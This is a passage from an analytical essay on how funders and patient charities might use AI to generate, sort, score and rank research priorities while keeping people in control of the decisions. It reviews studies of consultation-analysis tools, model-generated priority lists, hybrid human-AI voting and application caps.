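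Another argument for faster delegation is that the public has little control over research now. Irzık and Kurtulmus recount Kitcher's complaint that scientists and a privileged group of "paymasters" set priorities and tend to neglect the interests of less privileged people. An AI system that combined the preferences of a million patients could well be more responsive than the current arrangement. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this is a reason to make deliberation more inclusive, not to replace it.

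A panel works well where someone is willing to organise one. In many fields nobody is, and the realistic alternative to AI is a programme officer who sets priorities by habit. In those fields, a published AI ranking that drew on patients' stated preferences might give patients more say than they have ever had, provided that a person could overrule it and patients could object.

Bisht and colleagues argue that human judgment limits how fast science can go, because computers can work on many problems at once but people must judge one thing after another. Autonomous systems might also attempt risky problems that take many years, which scientists avoid because they need steady results.

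Deciding which judgments people must make themselves will matter more as AI improves, because those judgments will take up a larger share of research time. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 weeks, and people spend ten of them choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI makes the other 90 weeks' work ten times as fast, the cycle takes 19 weeks, and people's work accounts for more than half of it. Speeding up the rest even further can't bring the cycle below ten weeks.

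One weakness in the argument is that people can work in parallel. A single person judges one thing at a time, but 34 experts can score proposals simultaneously, and three workshop groups can discuss different questions. This does make their judgments harder to compare. People can also make fewer and broader judgments. A panel that decides once how to divide a budget between drugs, symptoms and diagnosis does not delay each later experiment.

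Bisht and colleagues mainly argue that present AI systems are not built for autonomous discovery. They identify choosing problems as one of the weaknesses, and do not advocate handing that choice to AI today. In their example, a system searching for a solid material to carry the current in batteries can look for materials that conduct well, but it does not decide whether conduction matters more than cheap manufacture or recycling. They also warn that AI draws researchers towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while AI adoption was associated with a fall of nearly 5% in the range of topics studied.

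Bisht and colleagues see the need for people to choose problems as a gap in the technology. They hope to close it by training future systems on public reviews of papers and research proposals, which record people's judgments about what is worth doing. Heidari and Mohseni would not regard that as a solution, however well it worked, because they think the issue is who has the right to choose.

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue for developing AI scientists and reforming scientific institutions at the same time. They say that most research extends or recombines existing ideas, and that AI can do this on a scale that people cannot. They would have people decide which possibilities matter, create new ways of thinking about a problem and take responsibility for where knowledge goes. Part of their case depends on the claim that great conceptual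 leaps still come from people, which a more capable system could disprove. Heidari and Mohseni avoid this weakness by assuming from the start that AI is better.

As a practical starting point, Jimenez and colleagues suggest that a person should explicitly authorise any physical experiment that an AI initiates, and any irreversible intervention, and that the laboratory should log the authorisation. They admit that nobody has worked out how to do this well. If an automated laboratory ran 500 experiments a day, a supervisor working eight hours would have less than a minute for each, and would soon be approving them without reading them. It would make more sense to authorise routine experiments in batches, within stated limits, and to keep individual approval for irreversible ones.

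### How much a short brief can decide

Researchers have already tried leaving the choice of research question almost entirely to AI. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes candidate questions and picks one itself. A person supplies only one or two sentences setting the area, in this case social problems that researchers can study with open data. The agent produced 77 candidate questions across nine fields.

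Over 13 development runs, changes to those sentences coincided with large shifts in the topics of both the candidates and the chosen papers. These were not controlled experiments, so other changes to the system could have contributed. But the results suggest that a two-sentence brief can do much to set the direction of research, and that a person could write one in a minute without realising how much influence it had.

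The procedure for writing questions also reflected value judgments. Its designers wanted to avoid questions that public data couldn't answer, which is sensible for an agent that has to finish a study by itself. A charity that copied the rule might exclude the question of why homeless people with cirrhosis see a doctor so late, because nobody has published the data.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes such arrangements on a scale from level 0, where AI only does the calculations and searches that people request, to level 5, where it identifies important problems and pursues them without human intervention. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments on a question that people have set. At level 4, it writes its own sub-questions within a broad area, while people set the goals, resources, ethical limits and points for review. A liver charity could let software work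 at level 4 on drugs for scarring and decide for itself how much to spend on drugs. The charity would move to level 5, perhaps without noticing, if it asked the software to divide the whole budget.

### Sorting the choices

A funder can decide in advance which choices need people by asking four questions about each:

- How much money or scarce laboratory time does it commit?
- Can someone undo it, and is anyone likely to?
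- Does it depend on values that well-informed people dispute?
- How many people will it affect?

Whether a choice involves disputed values is the best guide to who should make it, and the more people it affects, the wider the group that should have a say. Cost and reversibility determine whether people need to approve the choice beforehand or can correct it later. Heidari and Mohseni use similar tests to decide which AI findings people should work hardest to understand. They prioritize findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that bear on human direction.

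| | Cheap and easy to undo | Costly or hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little dispute about values, few people affected** | Software chooses and staff check a sample afterwards. Example: the order in which to simulate 400 similar proposals for blocking proteins involved in scarring. | A named specialist approves it beforehand. Example: using the last of a store of donated liver tissue. |
| **Disputed values, many people affected** | People set the rule, software applies it, and people revise it in the next round. Example: how much extra weight to give to benefits for today's patients when screening a longlist. | A panel deliberates before the funder commits. Example: dividing a ten-year budget between new drugs, relief of itching and earlier diagnosis. |

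Some choices are hard to classify. Specialists can choose between two equally priced tests for the same patients if everyone agrees that the more accurate test is better. They should still get approval before acting, because a mistake could affect millions of people. If a dispute about research on a very rare disease involves only 50 patients, the funder can ask them directly, which takes far less time than a full partnership.

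Whether a decision is easy to undo depends partly on whether anyone reviews it. A funder can restore a candidate that its software rejected, but if nobody looks at the rejected candidates, the rejection is permanent. Small choices also matter when software makes them thousands of times. Scoring one proposal slightly too low does little harm, but scoring every proposal about late diagnosis slightly too low makes the whole topic a lower priority, which is a decision the panel should make.

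In an emergency, the funder can shorten the meeting and still leave the decision to people. If a new virus began causing liver failure, representatives of patients and the public could agree in an afternoon to let AI run the investigation at full speed. That same afternoon, they could decide whether it should first look for a treatment for people already dying or a vaccine for everyone else.

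## Using AI to sort, summarise or rank the candidates

The liver charity's panel can use software for much of the preparation and still decide how to divide the budget. Software could group patients' survey answers, generate priorities, score a longlist, or help panel members find wording they can all accept. There is much better evidence for using software to group people's answers than to choose between them.

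### Sorting and summarising what people send in

The largest tests come from British government consultations, which resemble a partnership's first survey. Thousands of people write free-text answers, and staff must find the themes and record which answers mention each one. The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year and built a tool for this job with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI.

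The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes three steps. Several language models read the answers and draft a list of themes, including rare ones. Staff read a random sample of answers and correct the list. The models then mark the themes each answer mentions, keeping a mark only if most models agree on it.

In a blind test on 11 questions, the tool found about 75% of the themes that human analysts had identified separately. On 32 questions from live consultations, staff started from the tool's list and corrected it, and the tool had found 90% of the themes on the corrected lists. The 75% figure is the safer guide for a partnership, because people who start from a plausible list may not notice what is missing. At that rate, a partnership with 54 summary questions, like the one on faecal incontinence, would lose 13 or 14 of them unless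 someone put them back.

A second team of people might have missed some of those themes too. The Department for Transport found no study in which separate human teams drew up themes from the same answers and compared their lists, so it is hard to say how good 75% is.

Researchers usually judge the marking step by its F1 score, which combines recall (the share of the correct themes that the software found) with precision (the share of its marks that were correct):

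**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

If a patient writes about itching and sleeplessness and the software marks only itching, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. The transport tool's F1 score was 0.75 against marks that people made independently, and 0.93 against marks that people made by correcting the tool's output.

*Consult Evaluation* (2025), from another government team, the Incubator for AI, reports an even more favourable comparison. It tested a similar tool, Consult, on a consultation about disability benefits, with 125 reviewers checking 87,738 answers. Individual reviewers left Consult's marks unchanged on 73% of answers (F1 score 0.816), whereas two reviewers checking the same answer agreed exactly with each other only 65% of the time (F1 score 0.710). The evaluation concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

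However, the design favours the software, because every reviewer saw Consult's marks before deciding. Suppose two reviewers each keep 73% of the marks and choose independently which to change. Both will keep a given mark only about 53% of the time, so unless they often make identical changes, each will agree with the software more than with the other. Experts also revised the themes between the two comparisons, which may have made the later marking easier.

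Consult's mistakes were mostly omissions. Reviewers added 19,047 marks and removed 6,498. They said that about 3,200 answers (4.5%) raised something that was not on the list of themes. Incubator for AI takes this low rate as a sign that the list covered all the common themes, which is what a government department mainly needs to know. A partnership also needs the uncommon themes, and the dementia partnership's helpline staff could not have rescued those if a tool had already dropped them from the list.

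Consult did much worse at first on answers that people had sent through a campaign website. Its F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored only 0.48 against each other. A later check with one reviewer per answer gave 0.86. Because scores can vary this much, a partnership should test a tool on a few hundred of its own answers before relying on a published score, especially if a patient group has encouraged its members to respond.

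Smaller health studies have produced similar results. In *Analyzing patient perspectives with large language models*, people sorted 188 survey answers into the same categories as GPT-4 86.8% of the time, and agreed with each other 86.7% of the time. But GPT-4 had invented the categories, about three per question, so the study tested whether people could apply them, not whether they were the right ones. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding* looked at Australian news alerts and social media posts from the COVID-19 pandemic. Thirteen of the model's 20 themes fully matched the human analysis and seven partly matched it, yet the researchers rated all 20 "very reasonable". A theme can therefore sound right while missing part of what people said, as with the mesothelioma question about telephone support during chemotherapy.

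Neither government team found that its tool worked less well for particular groups. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability and 0.815 for people who did not. But the Department for Transport cites interview research by Ashwin and colleagues in which models' errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics, though in no consistent pattern.

The department estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. A partnership would save a smaller share, since sorting answers is a much smaller part of its work. But the tests support letting software do the first sort, as long as people read a random sample of the original answers before seeing the software's list.

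### Asking a model for the priorities

A chatbot can also list the priorities itself, without a survey. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* (Song, Adeloye and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to compare such a list with a CHNRI exercise, in which experts score ideas separately. Members of the International Society of Global Health proposed 163 ideas, and 42 experts scored them. In July 2023 the researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5, in a single prompt, for the greatest research priorities in order of importance, and it returned 14.

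The experts' first choice was research on how to expand vaccine and medicine production in low- and middle-income countries. Their second was how the WHO and similar bodies could better support those countries' preparations, and their third was how to make disease surveillance faster and more accurate. Song and colleagues report both "striking similarities and clear differences" between the experts' list and ChatGPT's. They found ChatGPT's priorities more theoretical, while the experts drew on what had recently gone wrong.

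In *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises*, Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2025) describe the two lists as remarkably similar, but note that ChatGPT's was broader. Broad items are easier to match. If a model proposes "better vaccines", that heading will match any vaccine idea on the experts' list, whether they ranked it first or near the bottom.

The WHO's exercise on traditional medicine made the same comparison with newer models. On 25 March 2025, Ahn and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Grok 3 one prompt asking for the top ten research priorities worldwide. Both the models and the experts prioritised research on whether treatments work and are safe, but the models put more emphasis on research capacity, policy and health systems. Nine of the experts' top ten priorities concerned the effects of treatments on patients, and only the tenth, on what helps or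 hinders the use of traditional medicine in health services, concerned systems.

The models and the experts had different tasks, which could explain much of this. The experts scored specific ideas against set criteria, including how far the research would reduce illness and death. The models received a one-sentence prompt with no ideas or criteria. A person given only that prompt might also have mentioned training more researchers. A fairer test would give the models the experts' 157 ideas and five criteria, and repeat the prompt several times to see how much the answers vary.

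Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2026), in *Exploring variation in research priorities generated by AI tools*, compared models with each other instead of with experts. In July 2025 they asked five tools for the 20 greatest research priorities for improving the treatment of cancer, HIV, COVID-19 and Alzheimer's disease. For each priority in a tool's top ten, they found the closest match in every other tool's 20, which gave 800 matches across the four diseases. Software represented each priority as a list of numbers, as when merging duplicates, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists in each match, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.

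| Tool | Average similarity of matches involving it | Average of all other matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.741 | 0.714 |
| Claude | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| ChatGPT | 0.732 | 0.720 |
| Perplexity | 0.711 | 0.735 |
| DeepSeek | 0.706 | 0.738 |

Gemini's priorities were the most typical and DeepSeek's the least, though the gaps are small. Perplexity and DeepSeek were the least similar pair. Perplexity's top ten had an average similarity of 0.66 to DeepSeek's list, while Gemini's averaged 0.77 to Claude's and ChatGPT's. The tools agreed more about cancer (0.79) than about Alzheimer's disease or COVID-19 (both 0.69).

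The content of the lists matters more to a funder than these decimals. For Alzheimer's disease, DeepSeek proposed gene therapies and ways to repair connections between brain cells, while Perplexity proposed support for family carers and better care at home and in hospital. None of these had a close match on the other list. For COVID-19, DeepSeek proposed antibodies that would work against new variants, and Perplexity proposed combining COVID-19 care with other health services. The contrast was imperfect, since Perplexity also listed research into the causes of Alzheimer's disease, but it reappeared three weeks later and again when the researchers reworded the prompt.

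A liver charity could face the same disagreement, with one tool favouring drugs for scarring and another favouring earlier diagnosis. The charity's judgment of significance would then depend on which tool an employee happened to subscribe to. Garry and colleagues suggest Gemini for people who want only one tool, and DeepSeek together with Perplexity for people who want contrasting views. The second suggestion is more useful, because a typical list is not necessarily a good one, and the researchers did not assess whether any of the priorities were good. The companies have updated their models since July 2025, so a charity should repeat the comparison before relying on this contrast.

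### Why agreement with experts does not show that a ranking is right

Rudan, who helped run both the pandemic and the WHO exercises, expects agreement between humans and AI to strengthen confidence in a conclusion. That would be reasonable if their views were independent, but models learn from text, and experts wrote much of the text about research priorities. If liver specialists have published thousands of papers on scarring and only a handful on itching, a model trained on those papers may neglect itching too. The specialists' list of priorities would then closely match the model's, and both would leave out what many patients want.

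Garry and colleagues say that ChatGPT in effect treats everything on the internet about a subject as expertise. It may cover far more people than a survey of 42 experts, but it excludes anyone who has left no trace online, such as a patient who has never written there about being unable to sleep.

If a partnership published its top ten before a model was trained, the model might also repeat the list without having judged the candidates. Garry and colleagues therefore want tests to limit the AI to evidence from before the human exercise was published, or to run the AI and human exercises at the same time, as the pandemic exercise did.

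Experts can also be the wrong standard. Patients and professionals disagreed sharply in the type 2 diabetes partnership, so a model that exactly reproduced the professionals' ranking would have got the patients' priorities badly wrong. Likewise, the WHO comparison cannot show that the models' emphasis on health systems was wrong, because people who live far from a clinic might have shared that emphasis.

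Garry and colleagues propose an experiment that would reveal more than comparing finished lists. Researchers would shuffle ten AI-generated priorities and, without disclosing their source, ask experts to rank them and judge whether each belonged on the list. If the experts accepted the items but ranked them differently from the model, the model would be more useful for filling gaps in a longlist than for ranking it. A partnership could run the same test with patients, whose answers would be more informative for a charity that serves them.

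### Scoring a longlist automatically

A language model can score 10,000 ideas, a task that would take an expert three and a half working weeks. Rudan and Sheikh (2025), in *Ideometrics*, propose a science of generating, evaluating and prioritising ideas, and place language models among more than 70 existing methods. They say that AI has begun to automate parts of this work. They also predict, as a hypothesis to test, that experts and language models together will score ideas more consistently or robustly than experts alone. The test would need to measure more than consistency, because a consistent scorer could also be consistently wrong.

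Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, provide the best evidence so far on whether such scores match scientists' opinions. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to judge AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. Each scientist received five hypotheses from a pool that 26 models had produced. The 6,749 who took part rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them.

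The researchers then gave three AI models the same instructions and rating scale. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models also gave most hypotheses similar scores, slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped. When thousands of candidates have nearly the same score, tiny differences determine which ones reach a panel.

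A correlation of 0.35 is better than chance but far too weak for choosing a shortlist. Suppose software scores 10,000 candidates, and its scores and the experts' would both follow a normal distribution. If the funder keeps the software's top 100, it will keep only about seven of the experts' top 100, compared with about one in a random draw. If it keeps the software's top 1,000, it will still lose about two-thirds of the experts' top 100. The judges in the study were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better, so a funder should measure the correlation for its own model and experts.

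Bao and colleagues got much better results by training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the scientists' ratings. In biology, the trained model correctly identified which hypothesis a scientist had rated as more novel in 69% of pairs, while the best general-purpose scoring model managed 49%, about chance. For comparison, the researchers looked at peer reviewers of conference papers, who agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. Judging papers is a different task, but the figure shows how often experts disagree.

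A charity with enough judgments from its patients could train a similar scorer on them. But the model would also learn its raters' biases. The scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and the probability that a hypothesis was true influenced their willingness to adopt it more than twice as much as its novelty did. A scorer trained on their judgments would probably mark down unusual ideas too. Its scores would also not reflect how much patients want relief from itching, because nobody asked the scientists about that.

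### Combining models' votes with experts' votes

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridQuestion*, built a complete process that starts with software and gives human judgment more weight as the list gets shorter. They used it to choose ten breakthroughs of 2025 and ten scientific questions for 2026, two each in AI, physics, chemistry, biology and economics.

The process begins with software that identifies popular and fast-rising topics in the research literature, supplemented by AI searches of news and industry reports. Six language models, three American and three Chinese, then each propose 100 questions in a field. The pool of 600 shrinks in three steps:

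| Candidates | Who votes | How the votes count |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 100 | Six language models | Each model approves 100 |
| 100 to 30 | 30 graduate students and 70 AI agents | Any number of approvals, all with equal weight |
| 30 to 10 | 10 professors and 30 AI agents | Ten votes each, with a professor's vote counting seven times |

The two highest-scoring questions in each field go on the final list. In the last round, the professors control 700 of the 1,000 points.

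The weighting can change the result. In the AI field, the professors gave seven votes, and the 30 AI agents none, to a question about how to build common standards for testing whether AI systems are reliable in the real world. With equal weights, the question would have scored 7 points, below the candidates' average of about 13. With the sevenfold weighting, it scored 49, above the average of 33.

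In that field, Zhao and colleagues found that people and AI agents agreed more about past breakthroughs than about future questions. They compared the two groups' votes using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the votes are spread identically and rises as they diverge. In the last round it was 0.209 for breakthroughs and 0.352 for questions. They conclude that human judgment remains essential for questions about the future. This fits the evidence, but some of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. The researchers acknowledge that professors may also disagree with each other more about the future than about the past. They did not test this by comparing one group of professors with another.

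The AI voters were also less varied than they appeared. The researchers gave each agent its own specialism and background, but all 100 ran on GPT-5, which was also one of the six models that proposed questions. Their votes may therefore repeat a single preference. In the second round, the agents made up 70% of the voters, so they could remove a question that most of the students supported.

The models eliminated 500 candidates in each field before any person voted. A question like the one about reliability standards, which appealed to professors but to none of the agents, could easily have been eliminated then. The sevenfold weighting gives people control over the last 30 questions but can't restore any that the models have already dropped. A funder that copied this design would do better to use some of its human votes in the first round, even if each person read only a small random share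 of the 600 candidates.

### Whether AI proposals are too alike

Taking proposals from six models helps little if they all propose much the same thing. In Bisht and colleagues' "hypothesis hivemind" experiment, ten hypotheses from ten models contained barely more distinct ideas than ten from one model. The experiment gave 12 models two tasks. In the first, they read a summary of a paper's experiments and tried to work out the hypothesis behind them, so similar answers were desirable. The second called for variety, as the models read the full paper and proposed new hypotheses.

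The answers to the second task were only slightly more varied. On materials science papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average cosine similarity of 0.64, while repeated answers from a single model averaged 0.72. On biology papers, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. Bisht and colleagues suspect the similarity comes from a late stage of training in which developers adjust models towards answers that human raters prefer, since raters tend to like what is familiar. They argue that adding an AI critic would not solve this, because a critic can only reorder the ideas the model has already produced.

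The experiment borrowed its method from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which compared open-ended answers from 25 models. For each prompt, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average. Two models from the same Chinese model family wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study had no proper baseline. It compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. Two answers to one prompt share a topic and vocabulary, so they can score as similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. Answer pairs in the original study passed it two to three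 times as often, so some of the repetition is probably real.

The objection also weakens the hypothesis experiment. Two new hypotheses about the same battery material will both mention batteries, conduction and the material's name, which raises their similarity whatever they propose. Bisht and colleagues compared the models only with each other, not with scientists extending the same papers. Scientists might have scored 0.6 too, so we can't conclude from the experiment that people would have provided more variety.

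Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a change to the prompt, which a funder could easily try, reliably made answers more varied. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But 132 answers gave several metaphors instead of one, and most of the rare comparisons appeared only in those. A funder might get more variety by asking for 20 different hypotheses in one answer than by asking for one hypothesis 20 times.

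Bao and colleagues compared the models' hypotheses with the scientists' own. They found that models that don't work through a problem before answering produced very similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models, which do, produced a wider range of hypotheses that differed from each other's and from the scientists'. Choosing a reasoning model is therefore another easy way to get variety.

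Scientists only occasionally proposed null hypotheses, which are claims that something has no effect, or that two things do not differ or are not related. All 26 models, including two systems that could search the web, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues think this is because journals publish relatively few null results, so models rarely see any.

This matters for a patient charity because people with cirrhosis may want to know whether a diet they find miserable makes any difference, or whether a cheaper drug works as well as an expensive one. If AI systems supply most of the longlist, it may contain few such questions even before any filtering. The study measured what models propose when not asked for null hypotheses, so a charity can ask for them explicitly and count how many it gets.

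Published research shows signs of the same trend. Bao and colleagues examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share whose abstracts reported no null result had been falling until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, then rose in both fields. The timing makes AI a plausible cause but does not rule out others.

Hao and colleagues' study, which linked the adoption of AI to a narrower range of topics, may also help explain why scientists would accept that narrowing. According to Bisht and colleagues' summary, scientists who used AI received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. Adoption was also associated with a 22% fall in how much scientists engaged with one another's work. Successful scientists may adopt AI sooner, which would explain part of the difference in citations. But if AI does help individual careers while narrowing the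 field, no scientist has much reason to change course alone, and a funder that wants neglected questions studied will have to pay for them deliberately.

### Helping people deliberate

When a model produces the list, patients and doctors have no chance to persuade each other. Garry and colleagues warn that people may feel such a list has come out of nowhere and have little enthusiasm for acting on it. They think an exercise run only by AI could work where people have recently carried out several of their own and those affected are already involved. In other cases, software would have to support discussion rather than replace it.

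The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the one with the most predicted support. Members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

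Those groups discussed public policy in Britain, not research priorities. They also wrote to the system instead of talking to each other. At a partnership's workshop, a doctor who has never thought much about itching can listen to and question a patient who has not slept properly for a year because of it. A well-drafted group statement might record the outcome of that conversation, but reading it would not necessarily change the doctor's mind in the same way.

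This kind of mediation can easily involve more people, because software can run many groups at once. It does much less to increase the number of questions each person can consider. Suppose a group needs 20 minutes to write opinions on one question, read the draft and criticise it. In six hours it would cover 18 questions, fewer than the 26 that a workshop can discuss. A hundred groups of five would involve 500 people, but if they all considered the same list, they would still cover only 18 questions.

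The organisers could give each group a different list and cover 1,800 questions in a day. But only five people would judge each question, and they would not have compared it with the 1,782 questions on the other lists. The organisers would still need a way to choose among the questions that the hundred groups liked best, and if they used software for that, they would again be relying on automated ranking.

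Good summaries might help more. If a clear summary of the evidence cut the discussion of each question from about 14 minutes to 10, workshop participants could discuss 36 questions in six hours instead of 26. That would be a real gain for a partnership with 54 summary questions, but a funder with 10,000 candidates would still leave 99.6% of them undiscussed, compared with 99.7% before.

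## Designing the process so that people set the direction without reading every proposal

Since shorter discussions barely help with a list of 10,000 candidates, a funder has to change what people discuss, limit how many candidates it receives, or change how it chooses among the good ones. Public funders have already tried several of these approaches to cope with too many grant applications, and each involves a tradeoff.

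### Discussing the criteria and letting software apply them

A panel that can't read 10,000 candidates can still decide what a good one looks like. It chooses the criteria and how much each one counts, and software does the scoring. Suppose a liver charity scores candidates on feasibility and equity, with weights that add up to 1:

**Score = feasibility weight × feasibility score + equity weight × equity score**

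Idea A would test existing drugs on liver cells. Idea B would take liver checks to hostels for homeless people.

| | Feasibility | Equity | Score with equal weights | Score with 0.7 on feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Idea B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

B wins with equal weights, and A wins if feasibility gets a weight of 0.7. The two ideas tie when that weight is about 0.57, so the panel can settle this pair by deciding whether feasibility deserves more or less than that, without agreeing on an exact figure.

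A weighted average lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. If panel members think that no amount of feasibility excuses neglecting people who already get poor care, they can set a minimum equity score. A minimum of 0.5 would exclude A whatever the weights.

The panel can also divide the shortlist between themes before scoring starts. If it gives late diagnosis 40% of the places, scarring 35% and itching 25%, 5,000 proposals about scarring proteins compete only for the scarring places. If too few proposals address itching to fill its places, the charity knows it should ask for more.

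The CHNRI method has included a weighting step from the start. According to *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, the method's designers thought most of the public lacked the knowledge to propose or score research ideas, so they asked the public to weight the criteria instead. Funders and politicians tend to favour reducing disease, programme managers tend to favour what health services can deliver, and the public often stresses equity and ethics.

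*Setting national research priorities for difficult-to-treat depression in the UK between 2021-2026* describes an online survey in which 25 people, mostly patients and carers, ranked five criteria from 5 (most important) to 1. The averages were 4.08 for effectiveness, 4.00 for impact on health, 2.72 for equity, 2.36 for deliverability and 1.84 for answerability. The researchers divided each average by 3, the value every criterion would have had if people considered them equally important, and used the results to weight the experts' scores. Effectiveness therefore counted about 2.2 times as much as answerability.

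Equity came only third, so organisers should ask people what they value rather than assume they will choose equity. Ranking is also a crude way to ask, because someone who cared only about equity still had to give four points to another criterion. If people could have divided 100 points as they liked, they could have shown how strongly they felt.

Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues (2019), in *Setting weights for fifteen CHNRI criteria at the global and regional level*, report that more than 75% of CHNRI exercises had left out wider stakeholders, perhaps because it is hard to assemble a group from the public. They recruited people to weight the criteria through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. As in the depression survey, this made weighting cheap, but the participants did not deliberate. It is unclear how much a discussion would have changed their weights.

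### Why the first set of weights needs revising

People often don't know exactly what they mean by a criterion until they see which proposals it selects. For example, a panel might give feasibility a weight of 0.7 and then find that the 20 top-ranked proposals are all in vitro drug tests.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people grading the output of language models revised their criteria as they graded, which it calls "criteria drift". Teachers do something similar when they change a marking scheme after reading the first few essays and then have to regrade them. Replacing the model can also change the output, so a panel may need to look again even if its values have stayed the same.

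The panel can revise its weights by comparing pairs of real candidates. Members who prefer B to A imply that feasibility should have a weight below 0.57. If idea C scores 0.8 for feasibility and 0.5 for equity, while idea D scores 0.5 and 0.7, the two tie when feasibility has a weight of 0.40, so members who prefer C imply a higher weight. Together, these two choices narrow the range to between 0.40 and 0.57. If no weight fits all the panel's choices, the members probably care about something missing from the criteria, such as how soon patients would benefit.

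But the panel might be reacting to the particular examples it saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people added and refined criteria after seeing output, and raises the question of how much these changes depended on those particular outputs. One moving proposal about a child with liver disease could shift the weights for all 10,000 candidates.

To guard against this, staff can draw two random samples of candidates. The panel revises its weights using the first sample, then checks whether it agrees with how the revised weights rank the second. The samples should include low-ranked candidates, because the panel can't see what the weights exclude by looking only at the top of the list. Staff should also hide the names of applicants and institutions, so that nobody can adjust the weights to help a friend.

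### Limiting how many proposals arrive

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, capped applications at six per lead scientist per calendar year from 25 September 2025 (NIH, 2025). It had evidence that AI tools had let individual scientists submit more than 40 distinct applications each in a single round. It also stopped considering applications that AI had substantially developed.

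NIH's cap of six applications per person was unlikely to reduce the total by much. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If 1,000 applicants sent 2,000 applications, for example, and 13 of them sent ten each, a limit of six would remove 52 applications, or 2.6% of the total.

Applications to NIH kept rising despite the cap, though the total might have been higher without it. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round and more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, before the small-business deadlines had passed.

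NIH has responded by reducing the share of applications that most review meetings discuss from about half to 30–35%. Reviewers vote to label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", and NIH can still fund those applications.

NIH originally cut the discussions to clear a backlog, not because of AI. It had cancelled more than 370 review meetings, covering over 24,000 applications, between 1 October and 14 November 2025, when its federal funding lapsed (Reed, 2025, *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*). By September 2026, it was keeping the cuts because of the number of new applications.

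Other funders have set tighter limits. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) now allows one project proposal per researcher in any 12 months, after its *Greater demand, fewer financial resources* reported a 55% rise in proposals since October 2021. In Denmark, a law that took effect in January 2026 lets the Independent Research Fund Denmark limit applications and temporarily bar people whose proposals are far from competitive. The fund has since set a limit of one application a year, according to its *All 2026 calls are now open* (2026). A limit of one will affect many more people than a limit of six, but both limits are too new to judge.

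Caps can also be hard to keep. On 16 April 2026, the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across Europe, announced that rejected applicants would have to wait a year longer before applying again. Science|Business reported that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter that opposed the change and suggested a two-stage application process instead. After 13 days, the ERC (2026) withdrew the new rules for most of its grants, though it kept wider restrictions for grants to teams.

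Even an effective cap hides some of the selection from the funder. A scientist limited to six ideas can ask an AI system for 60 and submit the six it ranks highest. The funder then receives a manageable list but never sees the other 54. The same happens if a funder asks its own AI system for 500 ideas instead of 30,000, and the system generates more than 500 but reports only those it ranks highest. To avoid this, the funder can stop the system after 500 ideas, or take a random 500 from everything it generated.

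A ban on AI-written proposals is weaker still. Times Higher Education reports that Rees and Wilsdon, whose analysis of 12 funders found the sharp rise in applications, call such bans "impossible to enforce". They would rather judge applicants' teams and past work than written proposals, and use AI to compare applicants' records and shortlist them. That could save a lot of reading, but it would favour the questions that established scientists already study over those with no publication record behind them, such as a patient's question about itching.

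### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't tell which of 300 good candidates is best, the funder can draw lots. Usually, reviewers reject the weak applications without ranking the rest, and the funder draws the winners from those that remain. *Research Funding*, an early proposal for such a lottery, suggested that a funder with money for 10% of applications might put the best 20% to 30% into the draw. Each researcher could enter one application per draw, and those who lost could enter again four months later.

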